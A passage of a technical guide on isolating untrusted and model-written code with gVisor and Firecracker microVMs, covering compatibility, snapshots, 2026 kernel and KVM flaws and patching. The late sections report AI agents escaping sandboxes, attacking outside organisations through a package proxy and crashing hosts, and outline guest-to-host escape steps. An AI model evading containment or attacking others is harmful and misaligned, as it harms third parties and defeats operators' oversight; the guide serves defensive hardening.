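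When a program uses a feature that gVisor doesn't provide, it usually gets an error such as "function not implemented" or "operation not permitted". The user often never sees the error, because many programs try a newer system call first and use an older one if it fails. Programs normally do this with io_uring, a fast method of reading and writing that gVisor turns off by default.

Partial support is harder to diagnose because the call may appear to succeed. A script can watch a folder for changes, but gVisor reports only changes made inside the sandbox, so the script may wait forever for a file that a program on the host has already added. A script that measures its own peak memory through the standard call gets no usable figure. gVisor also doesn't guarantee that one of the calls for saving memory to disk writes everything, which could matter to a database after a crash.

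gVisor can't enforce memory or processor limits between programs in the same sandbox, although the host can limit the sandbox as a whole. A command that might starve the others therefore needs its own sandbox. Scripts also can't mount a disk or run KVM virtual machines inside gVisor. Coding agents seem to run with few problems. Among the applications it has tested, the gVisor project lists Claude Code as compatible and Docker inside gVisor as partly supported.

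### What Tencent found

The best public evidence on compatibility comes from Tencent, which uses gVisor to train coding agents. During training, a model tries to fix a real software project, and the project's tests check whether the fix works. If the sandbox makes a correct fix fail, the model learns from a false result.

Tan and colleagues chose gVisor because it fits into Docker and Kubernetes, needs no separate guest kernel to maintain, and runs on ordinary rented virtual machines. They say microVMs must run on bare metal, which is an overstatement, since some clouds offer nested virtualization. But at Tencent's scale, avoiding bare metal could save a lot of money.

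In its side-by-side comparisons with ordinary containers, the team discarded differences that came from random noise and had AI agents read the logs and source code of the rest. The agents sorted each failure by cause, and engineers reviewed the proposed fixes. These are the pass rates for the whole set and four of its ten collections of tasks:

| Task collection | Cases | Ordinary container | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
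|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

After the fixes, gVisor did slightly better overall than the ordinary container. A sandbox doesn't make code more correct, so this small lead probably reflects unreliable tests and differences between runs. It also hides some remaining failures, such as the two of 89 terminal-bench2 tasks that still failed only in gVisor. The overall result is impressive, but an operator whose work resembles one of the weaker collections should expect a few problems.

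Some of the failures were bugs in gVisor. In one, the terminal program tmux kept a processor core 96.6% busy while idle, because gVisor's version of the poll call changed a value that Linux leaves alone. After the fix, the load fell to zero. Another project failed 16 tests because gVisor lacked a call for copying part of a file, and one more test timed out waiting for a file-change notice that gVisor never sent. The engineers have since contributed more than ten fixes to gVisor. None of the bugs they describe was a security hole, but Go doesn't prevent logical mistakes of this kind.

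Other failures came from bugs outside gVisor. An Android project often failed in gVisor because one part of the build was deleting a folder while another was still writing to it. When the engineers ran the same build seven times in an ordinary container, it failed five times. gVisor's slower system calls had made an existing timing bug more likely to appear. The team advises repeating every failure in an ordinary container before attributing it to gVisor. Any operator can do this with a few dozen typical scripts.

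Tencent's figures come from its own engineers, and they don't test whether a hostile program can get out.

### Turning it on and checking that it works

gVisor comes as a program called `runsc`, which takes the place of the program that normally starts containers. After installing it, an administrator adds it to Docker's configuration file, `/etc/docker/daemon.json`:

```
{
  "runtimes": {
    "runsc": {
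      "path": "/usr/local/bin/runsc",
      "runtimeArgs": ["--platform=systrap", "--directfs=false"]
    }
  }
}
```

Both arguments are optional. Systrap is the default anyway, and the other one selects the stricter file access described earlier. After restarting Docker, the administrator has to name gVisor for each container, because Docker otherwise uses its normal runtime:

```
docker run --rm --runtime=runsc alpine dmesg
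```

Running `dmesg` in a container shows whether it is using gVisor. The command prints the kernel's log, and inside gVisor the Sentry supplies a made-up one that begins with "Starting gVisor..." and continues with jokes such as "Digging up root...". If the output is a real Linux log or a permission error, the container is using the host's kernel.

In Kubernetes, the administrator installs `runsc` on the machines and creates a runtime class that refers to it. The hardened example that Podala Narasimha gives for model-written code selects that class in the first of these lines:

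```
runtimeClassName: gvisor
automountServiceAccountToken: false
```

The second line stops Kubernetes from putting one of its own access credentials into the sandbox. His example also makes the system files read-only and runs the code without administrator rights. The name `gvisor` is only a label the administrator chose, so it is worth running `dmesg` inside a live workload to confirm that it selects the right runtime.

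For security tests, engineers should use Docker or Kubernetes rather than the shortcut `runsc do`, which by default lets the sandbox read the host's whole file system. They should also check settings such as host networking and GPU access separately, because `dmesg` prints the same joke boot messages whether or not these are turned on.

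## How microVMs separate code from the host kernel

gVisor's compatibility problems come from rewriting Linux's system calls. A microVM avoids them by giving the script a real Linux kernel of its own. The operator assumes that an attacker may take over that kernel, and relies on the processor and a host program to contain the damage. The host program is the virtual machine monitor (VMM), which sets up the virtual machine and imitates its hardware.

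### Writing one file to disk

Suppose the spreadsheet assistant's script runs in a Firecracker microVM and saves its chart:

1. Python makes a write call to the guest kernel. The guest kernel copies the chart into its own memory and later works out which blocks of its disk to change.
2. The disk is virtual. The guest kernel's driver puts a request in a queue in the guest's memory, with the position on the disk and the location of the data. It then writes to a special address to signal that a request is waiting.
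3. That address has no real memory behind it, so the processor pauses the guest and passes control to KVM in the host kernel. KVM notifies Firecracker.
4. Firecracker reads the request, checks it, and makes an ordinary system call to write the data to a file on the host. That one file holds the guest's whole disk.
5. The host kernel carries out the write. Firecracker marks the request as finished, and KVM sends the guest an interrupt, the signal a device uses to get a kernel's attention.

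Python's own system call never reaches the host kernel. The chart's name, folder and permissions exist only inside the guest, and the host kernel handles only bytes at a position in a file that Firecracker already had open. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes giving the guest only a disk as a deliberate security choice. File systems are large and complicated, and a guest with only a disk can't reach much of the host's file system code. The drawback is that the operator can't share a folder with the guest, and has to put the spreadsheet on a disk image or send it over a connection.

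The version that Amazon's engineers tested in 2020 also ignored requests to force data onto the physical disk, so a power failure could lose a file that the script had apparently saved. They planned to fix this. The flaw hardly matters for a chart, but an operator who keeps databases in microVMs should check the disk settings.

### What the processor, KVM and the VMM each do

Most of the script's instructions run directly on the processor, which uses two sets of tables to translate the guest's memory addresses. The guest kernel controls one set, and the host controls the other, which restricts the guest to the memory that the host has assigned. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel can rearrange the guest's memory but can't address the host's or other guests' memory.

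When the guest does something the hardware can't complete alone, such as using a virtual disk, the processor stops it and returns control to the host. Engineers call this a VM exit. KVM handles some exits itself and passes others to the VMM. KVM also creates the guest's virtual processors and fills in the host's set of memory tables. The VMM loads the guest kernel at startup and imitates devices such as the disk and the network card.

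A flaw in KVM is worse than a flaw in the VMM because KVM is part of the host kernel. Agache and colleagues put KVM at about 120,000 lines of code, and a serious bug there can immediately give an attacker control of the whole host. The VMM is an ordinary process, so an attacker who takes it over gets only the access the operator has left to that process.

### Why Firecracker has so few devices

Before Firecracker, Lambda ran each function in a container and gave each customer a separate virtual machine. This isolated customers from each other, but Amazon's engineers found it hard to fill fixed-size virtual machines efficiently. They also still had to trade security against compatibility, because blocking system calls could break customers' programs. They drew up six requirements for a replacement and set numerical targets for some of them, but wrote that isolation remained "stubbornly qualitative".

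Agache and colleagues list four kinds of device in the 2020 version of Firecracker: network cards, disks, serial ports and part of an old keyboard controller. The keyboard code has fewer than 50 lines, the serial code around 250 and the disk code around 1,400, few enough for one person to review. The engineers left out USB, sound, video and the BIOS (the built-in software that starts an ordinary PC) because Lambda's functions didn't need them. Firecracker can't start Windows without major changes.

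Firecracker relies on Linux for scheduling, memory management and network interfaces. Its engineers explain that good schedulers can take decades to get right, and that Amazon's staff already knew the Linux tools. They can use `ps` to list the microVMs on a host and `kill` to stop one. The engineers accept that this makes Firecracker depend on more of the host kernel than a self-contained hypervisor would.

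A basic microVM needs only a guest kernel and a disk:

```
{
  "boot-source": {
    "kernel_image_path": "vmlinux",
    "boot_args": "console=ttyS0 reboot=k panic=1"
  },
  "drives": [
    {
      "drive_id": "rootfs",
      "path_on_host": "rootfs.ext4",
      "is_root_device": true,
      "is_read_only": false
    }
  ]
}
```

This microVM has no network card, so a planted instruction can't make it send the spreadsheet over the network. If the operator adds one, Firecracker can limit its traffic rate, but the operator still needs a firewall to restrict where the traffic goes.

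The device list has grown since 2020, so older descriptions need checking. Firecracker's current documentation also lists a direct socket between guest and host, a source of random numbers, a persistent-memory device and a way to add memory while the guest runs. Firecracker 1.13 added optional support for PCI, the standard way for a PC to connect its devices. In June 2026, Firecracker 1.16 added a preview of attaching devices to a running microVM. *What Is a Firecracker microVM?*, from the hosting company Fly.io, lists "minimal virtio devices only", which leaves out the serial port and the keyboard controller because they don't use virtio, a common standard for virtual devices.

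Each addition gives an attacker more code to try. OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug in the new PCI code that could let someone with administrator rights in the guest crash Firecracker, or possibly run code on the host. PCI support is off unless the operator passes `--enable-pci`, so the default setup did not use that code. An operator should turn on only the devices the work needs.

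### The jailer

Every microVM has its own Firecracker process. An attacker who takes over that process gains little from the guest's memory and disk, which they control already. What they want is the process's access to the host, and a companion program called the jailer removes most of it before the guest starts:

1. It creates a nearly empty folder containing the Firecracker program and the files this microVM needs, and makes it the root directory of the process.
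2. It adds device files for KVM and the virtual network card.
3. If the operator has requested it, the jailer moves the process into a separate network namespace and gives it a separate list of processes.
4. It gives up administrator rights and starts Firecracker.

According to Firecracker's jailer guide, the network and PID namespaces in step 3 apply only if the operator supplies `--netns` and `--new-pid-ns`.

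A seccomp filter limits the system calls that Firecracker can make. In 2020 it allowed 24 calls and checked the arguments of each, while Docker's default filter allowed about 300 calls. It also allowed 30 device commands, 22 of which KVM needed. Firecracker now uses a separate filter for each of its threads, and its *Production Host Setup Recommendations* confirms that the strictest filtering is the default.

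Threads in one process share memory, so an attacker who controls one may be able to interfere with another that has a looser filter. crosvm, the VMM from which Firecracker began, separates devices more thoroughly. It can run each device in its own process, with its own namespaces and filter, so a bug in the disk code doesn't immediately give an attacker control of the network card. Firecracker's simpler single-process design is easier to accept because each process serves only one tenant.

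Some products use Firecracker without the jailer. Crabbox, a tool that can run sandboxes on Firecracker, doesn't support the jailer yet and reports an error if someone configures it. A company that buys sandboxes "powered by Firecracker" should ask whether the jailer is on.

The jailer doesn't prevent side channels, so Agache and colleagues recommend changes to the host. They advise operators to turn off hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core, and to stop the host from merging identical pages of memory. They also recommend disabling swap, avoiding shared files and choosing memory hardware that resists a known attack on neighbouring memory cells. Amazon does all of this for Lambda. A small company that installs Firecracker with default host settings doesn't get the same protection.

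### How much smaller it is than QEMU

The usual comparison is with QEMU, the older and larger VMM. These are the figures in the 2020 paper:

| | Firecracker | QEMU |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated devices | Network, disk, serial, part of a keyboard controller | More than 40 |
| Lines of code | About 50,000 | More than 1.4 million |
| Host system calls | 24 allowed | Up to 270 used |

Counting only the VMMs, Firecracker has 96% less code than QEMU. Both also need KVM's 120,000 lines, and including those makes the reduction about 89%.

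The line count also exaggerates QEMU's risk. QEMU can emulate entire computers with other kinds of processor, which has nothing to do with isolating tenants. According to its security documentation, the developers promise isolation only when people use QEMU for virtualization, and they wrote much of the remaining code without this requirement in mind. A guest running on KVM can't reach most of that code, but it can reach the devices the operator has given it, which the documentation identifies as the attack surface.

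QEMU has a small machine type inspired by Firecracker. QEMU's *microvm Machine Type* describes it as a design for short-lived guests, with a short list of devices and no PCI. It turns on older devices by default for compatibility, according to QEMU's *‘microvm’ virtual platform (microvm)*, so the operator still has to configure it carefully.

A carefully configured QEMU is therefore closer to Firecracker than it appears in the table. Firecracker is still the better default for untrusted code because it is written in Rust, which is memory-safe like Go, and users can't accidentally enable devices it lacks. Northflank argues that choosing between Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, another VMM in Rust, makes no meaningful security difference for most uses. That is plausible because the two share a lot of code, but the argument doesn't extend to QEMU with many devices.

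### Kata Containers

Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods. Kata Containers gives each pod its own small virtual machine, and a helper program inside the virtual machine starts the containers. Containers in the same pod share the virtual machine's kernel, so a service should never put two customers' code in one pod.

Kata Containers needs a VMM to run its virtual machines, and Firecracker is one of the VMMs it can use, so the rule of thumb is wrong to present "Firecracker or Kata Containers" as alternatives. In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that Kata was one of several projects that relied on QEMU. Firecracker's documentation now lists Kata among the projects that have integrated Firecracker.

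Kata's isolation therefore depends on which VMM it starts and which devices that VMM provides. With QEMU, Kata normally shares the container's files from the host through a file-sharing service, which gives the guest more host code to attack. Firecracker has no such service, so Kata has to supply the files on a virtual disk. This takes more work to set up but keeps the protection described in the disk example. An engineer can run `ps` on a Kata host to see which VMM is running.

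### On a developer's own machine

KVM exists only on Linux, so microVM tools for Macs use Apple's virtualization software instead. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) found four open-source tools that run coding agents this way: SmolVM, Microsandbox, Shuru and VibeBox. He also tested Docker Sandboxes, which isn't open source, and his own tool, SideKernel.

SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes scored highest in Prasakis's 23 tests. The tests check whether a tool has features that users want, such as easy file sharing, but don't measure how hard it is to escape. Prasakis acknowledges that testing his own product could bias him, so he scores only whether a feature exists. He also surveyed 80 people, mostly through his own contacts and university, and found that fewer than 40% of those who use coding agents run them in a sandbox. He calls this an informal signal, which is fair for such a sample.

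Prasakis's comparison shows why a product's name isn't enough to identify its isolation boundary. OpenSandbox, for example, can use microVMs but defaults to a container that shares the host's kernel. Even in a microVM, an agent can read and change any folder the developer mounts, so Prasakis treats the network as a separate boundary.

### Snapshots and the danger of copies

Before the spreadsheet script can run in a new microVM, the guest kernel has to boot, and Python has to start and load its data libraries. Loading the libraries usually takes longest. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a draft by engineers at Amazon, cites measurements in which it took between 25% and 95% of startup time.

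A snapshot lets the operator do this work once. The operator starts one microVM, loads everything, pauses it, and saves its memory, its processor and device state, and a copy of its disk. To start another, the operator launches a new Firecracker process, which loads the saved state and resumes the guest where it stopped. The Amazon engineers measured restores as short as 4 milliseconds.

In June, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, launched Lambda MicroVMs for running code from users and models. Each microVM starts from a snapshot. *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* explains that AWS builds the environment from the customer's instructions, waits for the application to start and then takes the snapshot. The service can also save an idle session and resume it later, within a limit of eight hours' total running time. A spreadsheet customer could return from lunch to the same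 Python session, with the data still loaded.

Copies of a microVM snapshot are risky because they all start with the same memory. If the company takes the snapshot after Python has loaded its `random` module, Python has already chosen the module's starting value, so every customer's copy will produce the same "random" numbers. If a script uses those numbers to make a login token, one customer could predict another's token.

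Encryption can fail the same way. Many encryption methods need a nonce, a number that a program must never use twice with the same key. Two copies of a microVM may share a key and use the same nonce, which can expose the encrypted data. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* cites earlier researchers who used repeated snapshots to attack TLS 1.0, an old standard for encrypting web traffic.

Snapshots also save memory to a file, so a database password that is in memory when the operator takes the snapshot ends up in that file and in every copy.

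Linux can fix part of the problem. When Firecracker restores a microVM, it puts a new random identifier in the guest's memory and notifies the guest kernel. Since version 5.18, Linux has responded by resetting its random-number generator. A program that requests random numbers in the short gap between the guest resuming and the reset may get unsafe ones. From Linux 6.8, programs can wait for a signal that the reset has happened. For older kernels, or to close the gap completely, Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* recommends adding fresh random data and forcing a reset before the customer's code resumes.

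This resets only the kernel's generator. AWS engineer Chalios (2022) warned that other generators and identifiers inside the guest stay identical. Firecracker has no general solution for programs that keep their own random state, according to its guide. *Random generator state cloning*, guidance from the widely used encryption library Mbed TLS, makes each such application responsible for resetting its own generator.

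AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells customers to create identifiers and secrets only after a new microVM has started. For this, AWS provides a hook (a command that runs at each start) and a modified version of the OpenSSL encryption library. Operators who build their own service should do the same. The spreadsheet company should take its shared snapshot before any password or customer file enters the guest, then reset Python's random number generator and supply credentials after each restore. It should restore a snapshot of a customer's session only once, and only for that customer.

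### Practical limits

Firecracker needs a Linux host and permission to use `/dev/kvm`. On a rented virtual machine, this requires nested virtualization. Amazon avoids it by running Lambda on bare metal.

A provider may also withdraw nested virtualization at short notice. iximiuz Labs, a training site, did so after what it calls "a series of serious security vulnerabilities in KVM and the Linux kernel", and had to suspend its course *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer*. A company that depends on nested virtualization should know where it would move its sandboxes if its provider did the same.

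Firecracker is still the wrong choice for GPU work. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* ruled out GPUs and direct hardware access at its 2018 launch. The newer PCI support doesn't change this by itself, because it only connects Firecracker's virtual devices differently. Other VMMs, including QEMU, can give a guest a physical GPU. The graphics driver then runs in the guest, so a bug in it doesn't directly expose the host kernel, whereas with gVisor it can. A microVM is therefore the stronger option for strangers' GPU code if the operator can give each guest a whole GPU.

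The processor type can also be a problem. At launch, Lambda MicroVMs ran only on ARM processors, so packages available only for x86 didn't work there. Otherwise, compatibility is very good. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that they had found no software that failed in a Firecracker microVM, except programs that needed particular hardware.

The operator also has to keep the guest kernels up to date. Updating the host doesn't change them, and a snapshot preserves the kernel that was running when it was taken. After a security update, the operator has to build a new snapshot and retire microVMs that started from the old one. Amazon patches a Lambda host by replacing its complete software image, then checks that the update has reached every machine. In 2020, it kept no function's environment for longer than 12 hours. An outdated guest kernel makes an attack easier to start, though it doesn't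 directly expose the host.

### Getting out of a microVM

An attacker who has planted an exploit in the script would normally have to get through these steps:

1. Take control of the guest kernel. An ordinary program can only make the guest kernel send well-formed requests to the virtual disk. An attacker who controls the kernel can write anything into the queue. Many sandboxes give the script administrator rights in the guest, which makes this step easy.
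2. Exploit the VMM. The attacker might send a disk request with an impossible length or address, hoping that Firecracker checks it wrongly and overwrites its own memory. By QEMU's definition, a guest has escaped once it can run code in the VMM's process.
3. Leave the jail. The VMM's process has almost no files or privileges, so the attacker needs a flaw in the host kernel that the permitted system calls can reach.

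A flaw in KVM can let an attacker move from the guest directly into the host kernel, bypassing the VMM and the jailer. Some processor flaws allow a similar bypass.

gVisor and a microVM leave different parts of the host within reach:

| Part of the host | gVisor with Systrap | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | Those the Sentry's filter permits | Those the VMM's filter permits |
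| Files | Real files in shared folders, by default | One file for each virtual disk |
| Network | A virtual network device and the host's packet handling | Much the same |
| Memory | The host manages the script's memory directly | The host supplies the memory, and the guest kernel divides it up |
| KVM | Not used | Used constantly |
| Processor | Shared caches and other side channels | The same |

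Agache and colleagues cite two findings in favour of virtualization. One research team found that virtual machines call fewer host kernel functions than programs that use the host kernel directly. Another found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code. Amazon's engineers say, from experience rather than measurement, that virtual machine monitors mostly use this well-tested code. As the paper reports them, neither finding compares a microVM with gVisor.

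Based on the table, a microVM is still the better choice for strangers' code. With gVisor, the host kernel handles the script's files and memory fairly directly, while in a microVM a separate Linux kernel does most of that work. However, microVMs rely on KVM, a part of the host kernel that gVisor's Systrap platform doesn't use. An operator who moves from gVisor to microVMs and leaves the host kernel unpatched for months may expose a known KVM flaw that strangers couldn't reach before.

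## How sandboxes have failed, and what to patch and close

Whether gVisor or a microVM would have helped in the 2026 cases depends on which part of the sandbox failed. From April onwards, researchers published serious flaws in the shared Linux kernel and then in KVM itself, and unpatched KVM flaws were a practical danger that year. In July, models at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems from their test environments over the network, and a stronger kernel boundary would not have stopped them.

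### Copy Fail and the shared kernel

On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in a Linux kernel module that gives programs access to fast encryption. It let an ordinary user become root, the administrator account with full control of the machine. According to *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026), by CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, every mainstream Linux distribution with a kernel built since 2017 is vulnerable. Stanescu (2026) reports in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* that Ubuntu 26.04 was an exception.

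Stanescu warned that hostile code might use Copy Fail to escape a container, although nobody had yet published an exploit that did this. VPN Central's *CISA warns Linux Copy Fail flaw is being exploited* reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later warned that attackers were using the flaw to gain root access. Attackers can gain root access without escaping a container, so the warning doesn't show that anyone has used the flaw to escape one.

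Either gVisor or a microVM would have helped. Programs reach the faulty module through a special kind of socket. With gVisor's default settings, the Sentry can't open sockets on the host, so the script has no direct route to the module. In a microVM, the script reaches only the guest kernel's copy of the module, so it may become root in the guest but not on the host.

Operators with ordinary containers had to block the module instead. Ubuntu disabled it for its users on the day of the disclosure, accepting that some programs might not work without it. Docker's engineers tried to protect users whose hosts had no fix, but their first attempt broke 32-bit programs. Defenders could take these emergency measures only once they knew which module to block. gVisor and microVMs would have kept the script away from the host's module even before anyone had found the flaw.

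More flaws in the shared kernel followed. In May, the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed one called Dirty Frag, according to The Hacker News (2026). In July, Ubuntu's *USN-8617-1* (2026) announced a fix for Fragnesia, a flaw in the kernel's networking code that might also let an attacker escape a container. An operator who relied on containers for untrusted code would have needed several emergency updates in about three months. This is good evidence for the rule's minimum of gVisor, but it doesn't show whether gVisor is enough.

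### Three flaws in KVM

Kim also reported two flaws in KVM, called ITScape and Januscape. A third, Zapscape, came later. VirtFusion's *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*, a notice from a company that makes software for managing virtual machines, calls them "The KVM Escape Trilogy". In each case the attacker needs root or similar privileges inside a guest, which many sandboxes give the script anyway. The flaws affect different configurations:

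| Flaw | Hosts affected | Needs nested virtualization | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | Intel and AMD | Yes | A fixed kernel, with nesting off until then |
| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | ARM | No | The main kernel patch and two companion fixes |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | Intel and AMD | Yes | A fixed kernel, with nesting off until then |

Januscape had been in Linux since 2010. A guest that can run its own virtual machines can use it to crash the host, which also takes down every other tenant's virtual machine on that host. Kim says he also has an unpublished exploit that runs code on the host as root. This would also expose the other tenants' data.

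Accounts of what was public in July differ. *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")*, from Cozystack, an open-source platform for running virtual machines and Kubernetes clusters, refers to a working exploit. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* on Ubuntu's blog, describes published code that crashes the host and mentions only reports of a full exploit. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known attacks on real systems as of 8 July. Even code that only crashes the host is a serious problem for a public service. If a host fails without an obvious cause, the operator should save the logs and find out which guests were running before returning it to service.

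Firecracker's small size offers little protection against Januscape. The Hacker News notes that the exploit doesn't need QEMU or any other VMM, because the bug is entirely inside KVM. Cozystack says the restrictions its platform puts around each VMM don't stop the attack either, because every virtual machine has to use KVM's normal interface. A microVM host is safe from Januscape if its kernel has the fix or if its guests can't use nested virtualization.

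gVisor with Systrap doesn't use KVM, so it would have kept the script away from Januscape. The boundary that the rule ranks lower would have held here, while a microVM might have failed. It would be wrong to conclude from one flaw that strangers are safer in gVisor alone, since they would then share the host kernel that Copy Fail and Fragnesia affect.

Running gVisor inside each customer's virtual machine protects against both kinds of flaw better than either layer alone. An attacker would have to escape gVisor and become root in the guest before trying Januscape.

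Arnold warns that if a provider's hosts are vulnerable and it allows nested virtualization, another customer could attack the host that runs a company's rented virtual machine. The company can't fix this itself, because the provider has to patch its kernel. Providers that don't allow nesting aren't affected, but anyone who wants to run Firecracker on rented virtual machines needs a provider that allows it.

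Hosts that don't run virtual machines also need the patch. On systems such as Red Hat's, any user may be able to open KVM's device file, `/dev/kvm`, and Kim says an ordinary user could then use Januscape to become root. Ubuntu restricts the file to root and a special group. Arnold doesn't think the flaw can be reached from ordinary unprivileged containers, because they lack permission to start virtual machines.

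Turning nesting off does not protect against ITScape. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, an attacker needs only control of the guest kernel to become root on an ARM host. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* lists the primary impact as instability or denial of service. Operators who host strangers on shared ARM machines should plan for the worse outcome, since VirtFusion also says a tenant can run code as root on the host. gVisor with Systrap would again have avoided the faulty code.

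*When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026) uses the ITScape flaw to argue for minimal runtimes, where a flaw may exist but sandboxed code can't reach it. One flaw can't prove the general case, but the argument supports giving a guest as few features as possible.

Zapscape is a good reason to leave nesting off after patching Januscape. GajShield, a security vendor, says the published demonstration can go beyond crashing the host and create a file owned by root on it. Once a kernel with the Januscape fix was available, Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* told users they no longer needed to disable nesting, though they could keep it off as an extra precaution. On Debian 13, kernel 6.12.95 fixed Januscape, but Debian's *DSA-6415-1* lists 6.12.101 as the version that fixes Zapscape, so anyone who turned nesting back on between those two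 updates exposed the host again.

### How long a patched flaw stays open

Linux's developers publish a fix in the kernel's source code first. Each distribution, such as Debian or Ubuntu, then adapts the fix to its own kernels, tests it and releases a package. The operator still has to install the package and restart the host. Januscape's dates in July 2026 show how long this can take:

| Date | What happened |
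|---|---|
| 4 July | Linux's maintainers released fixed stable kernels |
| 6 July | The flaw became public |
| 10 July | An Ubuntu developer proposed the patch for Ubuntu's kernels |
| 11 July | Ubuntu listed the fix as pending for all seven releases in its table |
| 17 July | The patch was in the source code for Ubuntu 22.04, 24.04 and 26.04 |
| 18 July | Debian announced a fixed package for Debian 12 |
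| 26 July | Debian announced a fixed package for Debian 11 |

Security Affairs' *Januscape* gives the date of the fixed stable kernels. Bader (2026) confirmed the state of Ubuntu's source code on the Ubuntu kernel mailing list. Debian's *CVE-2026-53359* lists the first safe package for each Debian release. CERT-FR, the French government's security team, dates the packages for Debian 12 and 11 in *CERTFR-2026-AVI-0929* (2026) and *CERTFR-2026-AVI-0957* (2026).

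Debian 12 users waited 14 days after the upstream fix, and the flaw was public for 12 of them. Debian 11 users waited 22 days, 20 of them after disclosure. Operators who could install one of the new stable kernels directly didn't have to wait. Many companies choose older releases like these because they change slowly, but that can be a disadvantage on a host that runs strangers' code.

With Copy Fail, most of the delay came before disclosure. Linux's developers committed the fix on 1 April, and CERT-EU reported that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel when the flaw became public four weeks later. An attacker who recognises a security fix in Linux's public source code can start writing an exploit before most users can install the patch.

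Installing an update isn't always enough either. Ubuntu's automatic updates install a new kernel within 24 hours of release, according to Stanescu, but the machine keeps running the old one until someone restarts it. Debian's tracker still lists a vulnerable kernel in the main archive for Debian 12, with the fix only in the security archive. A host set up without the security archive can show no available updates and still be vulnerable.

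Until a patched package arrives, the operator may have to rely on a temporary setting, which can fail without warning. Cozystack had advised users to turn nesting off through the kernel's startup options. It later found that the change had no effect on some machines, because they start from a signed image with the options already built in. No error appeared, so an administrator who made the change would have believed the host was safe while nesting was still on.

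Severity scores don't help much in deciding what to patch first. Ubuntu gave Copy Fail 7.8 out of 10, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* gives Januscape the same score. Copy Fail is the emergency on a host that runs only ordinary containers, but Januscape is at least as urgent on one that offers nested virtualization to strangers. To set priorities, the operator needs to know which kernel features untrusted code can reach on each group of hosts.

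### Ways out that operators left open

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got out through a permitted package proxy, a route that neither gVisor nor a microVM closes. The proxy has the internet access that the sandbox lacks, so taking it over is an obvious way out. Anthropic's weak point was also a proxy. An operator should patch a proxy as urgently as the host kernel and restrict where the proxy can connect. For many jobs it's safer to leave the proxy out and preinstall the usual packages in the sandbox image. The spreadsheet assistant, for example, probably uses the same few dozen Python packages every day.

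That July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the systems of real organisations from tests its staff had misconfigured. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have corrected the configuration. A safer default would be to start every sandbox without network access and have staff add each permitted destination. If someone then forgets a setting, the test harmlessly fails to run.

In both cases the harm was to outside organisations. A kernel boundary mainly protects the host and its other tenants, so an operator can keep every customer's data safe and still let an agent attack somebody else.

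Researchers have also reported an escape from Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Switching to gVisor wouldn't obviously help, because Cowork would still need some access to the user's files. Users can limit the damage by sharing a folder made for the task instead of their whole documents folder, and by keeping passwords and login keys out of it.

### What models can do against a sandbox

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that leading models often escaped containers with common configuration mistakes but solved none of its hardest scenarios. In August, the security company Trail of Bits described in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* how a cyber-trained OpenAI model escaped a QEMU virtual machine three times, on a host with an older distribution and some processor protections turned off. The model also crashed the host of a Firecracker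 microVM but did not escape.

These tests used different models and targets, so they don't measure how fast models are improving. Trail of Bits tested only one host, and a better-maintained one might have lasted longer. Still, the result fits the design argument for Firecracker over a general-purpose QEMU machine. It also shows that a Firecracker host isn't necessarily reliable under attack, since a crash interrupts every tenant on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, so neither test shows the limit of what a model can do.

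Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Trail of Bits told the software's developers about the new flaws its test found. Ubuntu's developers used AI to help adapt the Januscape patch for two older releases, 18.04 and 22.04. Cozystack added the check for nesting to the instructions its users' coding agents follow when they install or upgrade a cluster.

Finding flaws faster should make widely used software safer over time, but a host stays exposed until it receives the fix. Ubuntu's patch for 22.04 was ready for review on 10 July and entered the source code about a week later, and the final package still had to be built and released. AI may have sped up writing the patch, but people still had to review and distribute it. Meanwhile, an attacker with a capable model can study the public fix. For the next few years, how quickly an operator patches may matter more than whether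 attackers or defenders have the better model.

### A checklist, with tests

An engineer should run these tests from inside a new sandbox, started exactly as in production, and repeat them whenever the host image or network rules change. On a developer's laptop, the tests for folders, credentials and network access matter most.

1. Update kernels within days and restart the hosts. Trail of Bits now considers a distribution with rapid updates a requirement for containing capable agents. The team should subscribe to the distributor's security notices and practise moving work off a host, so that an urgent restart doesn't have to wait for a quiet weekend. To test this, compare the running kernel with the fixed version in the distributor's notice. `uname -r` is enough on Ubuntu, while on Debian `uname -v` shows the full package version. Security Affairs recommends checking the package's changelog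 as well, because a distribution may add a fix without adopting the upstream version number. MicroVM guests need the same check, including those that start from a snapshot.

2. Turn nested virtualization off on every host whose guests don't need it. Arnold gives this command for checking Intel and AMD hosts:

```
grep . /sys/module/kvm_{amd,intel}/parameters/nested
```

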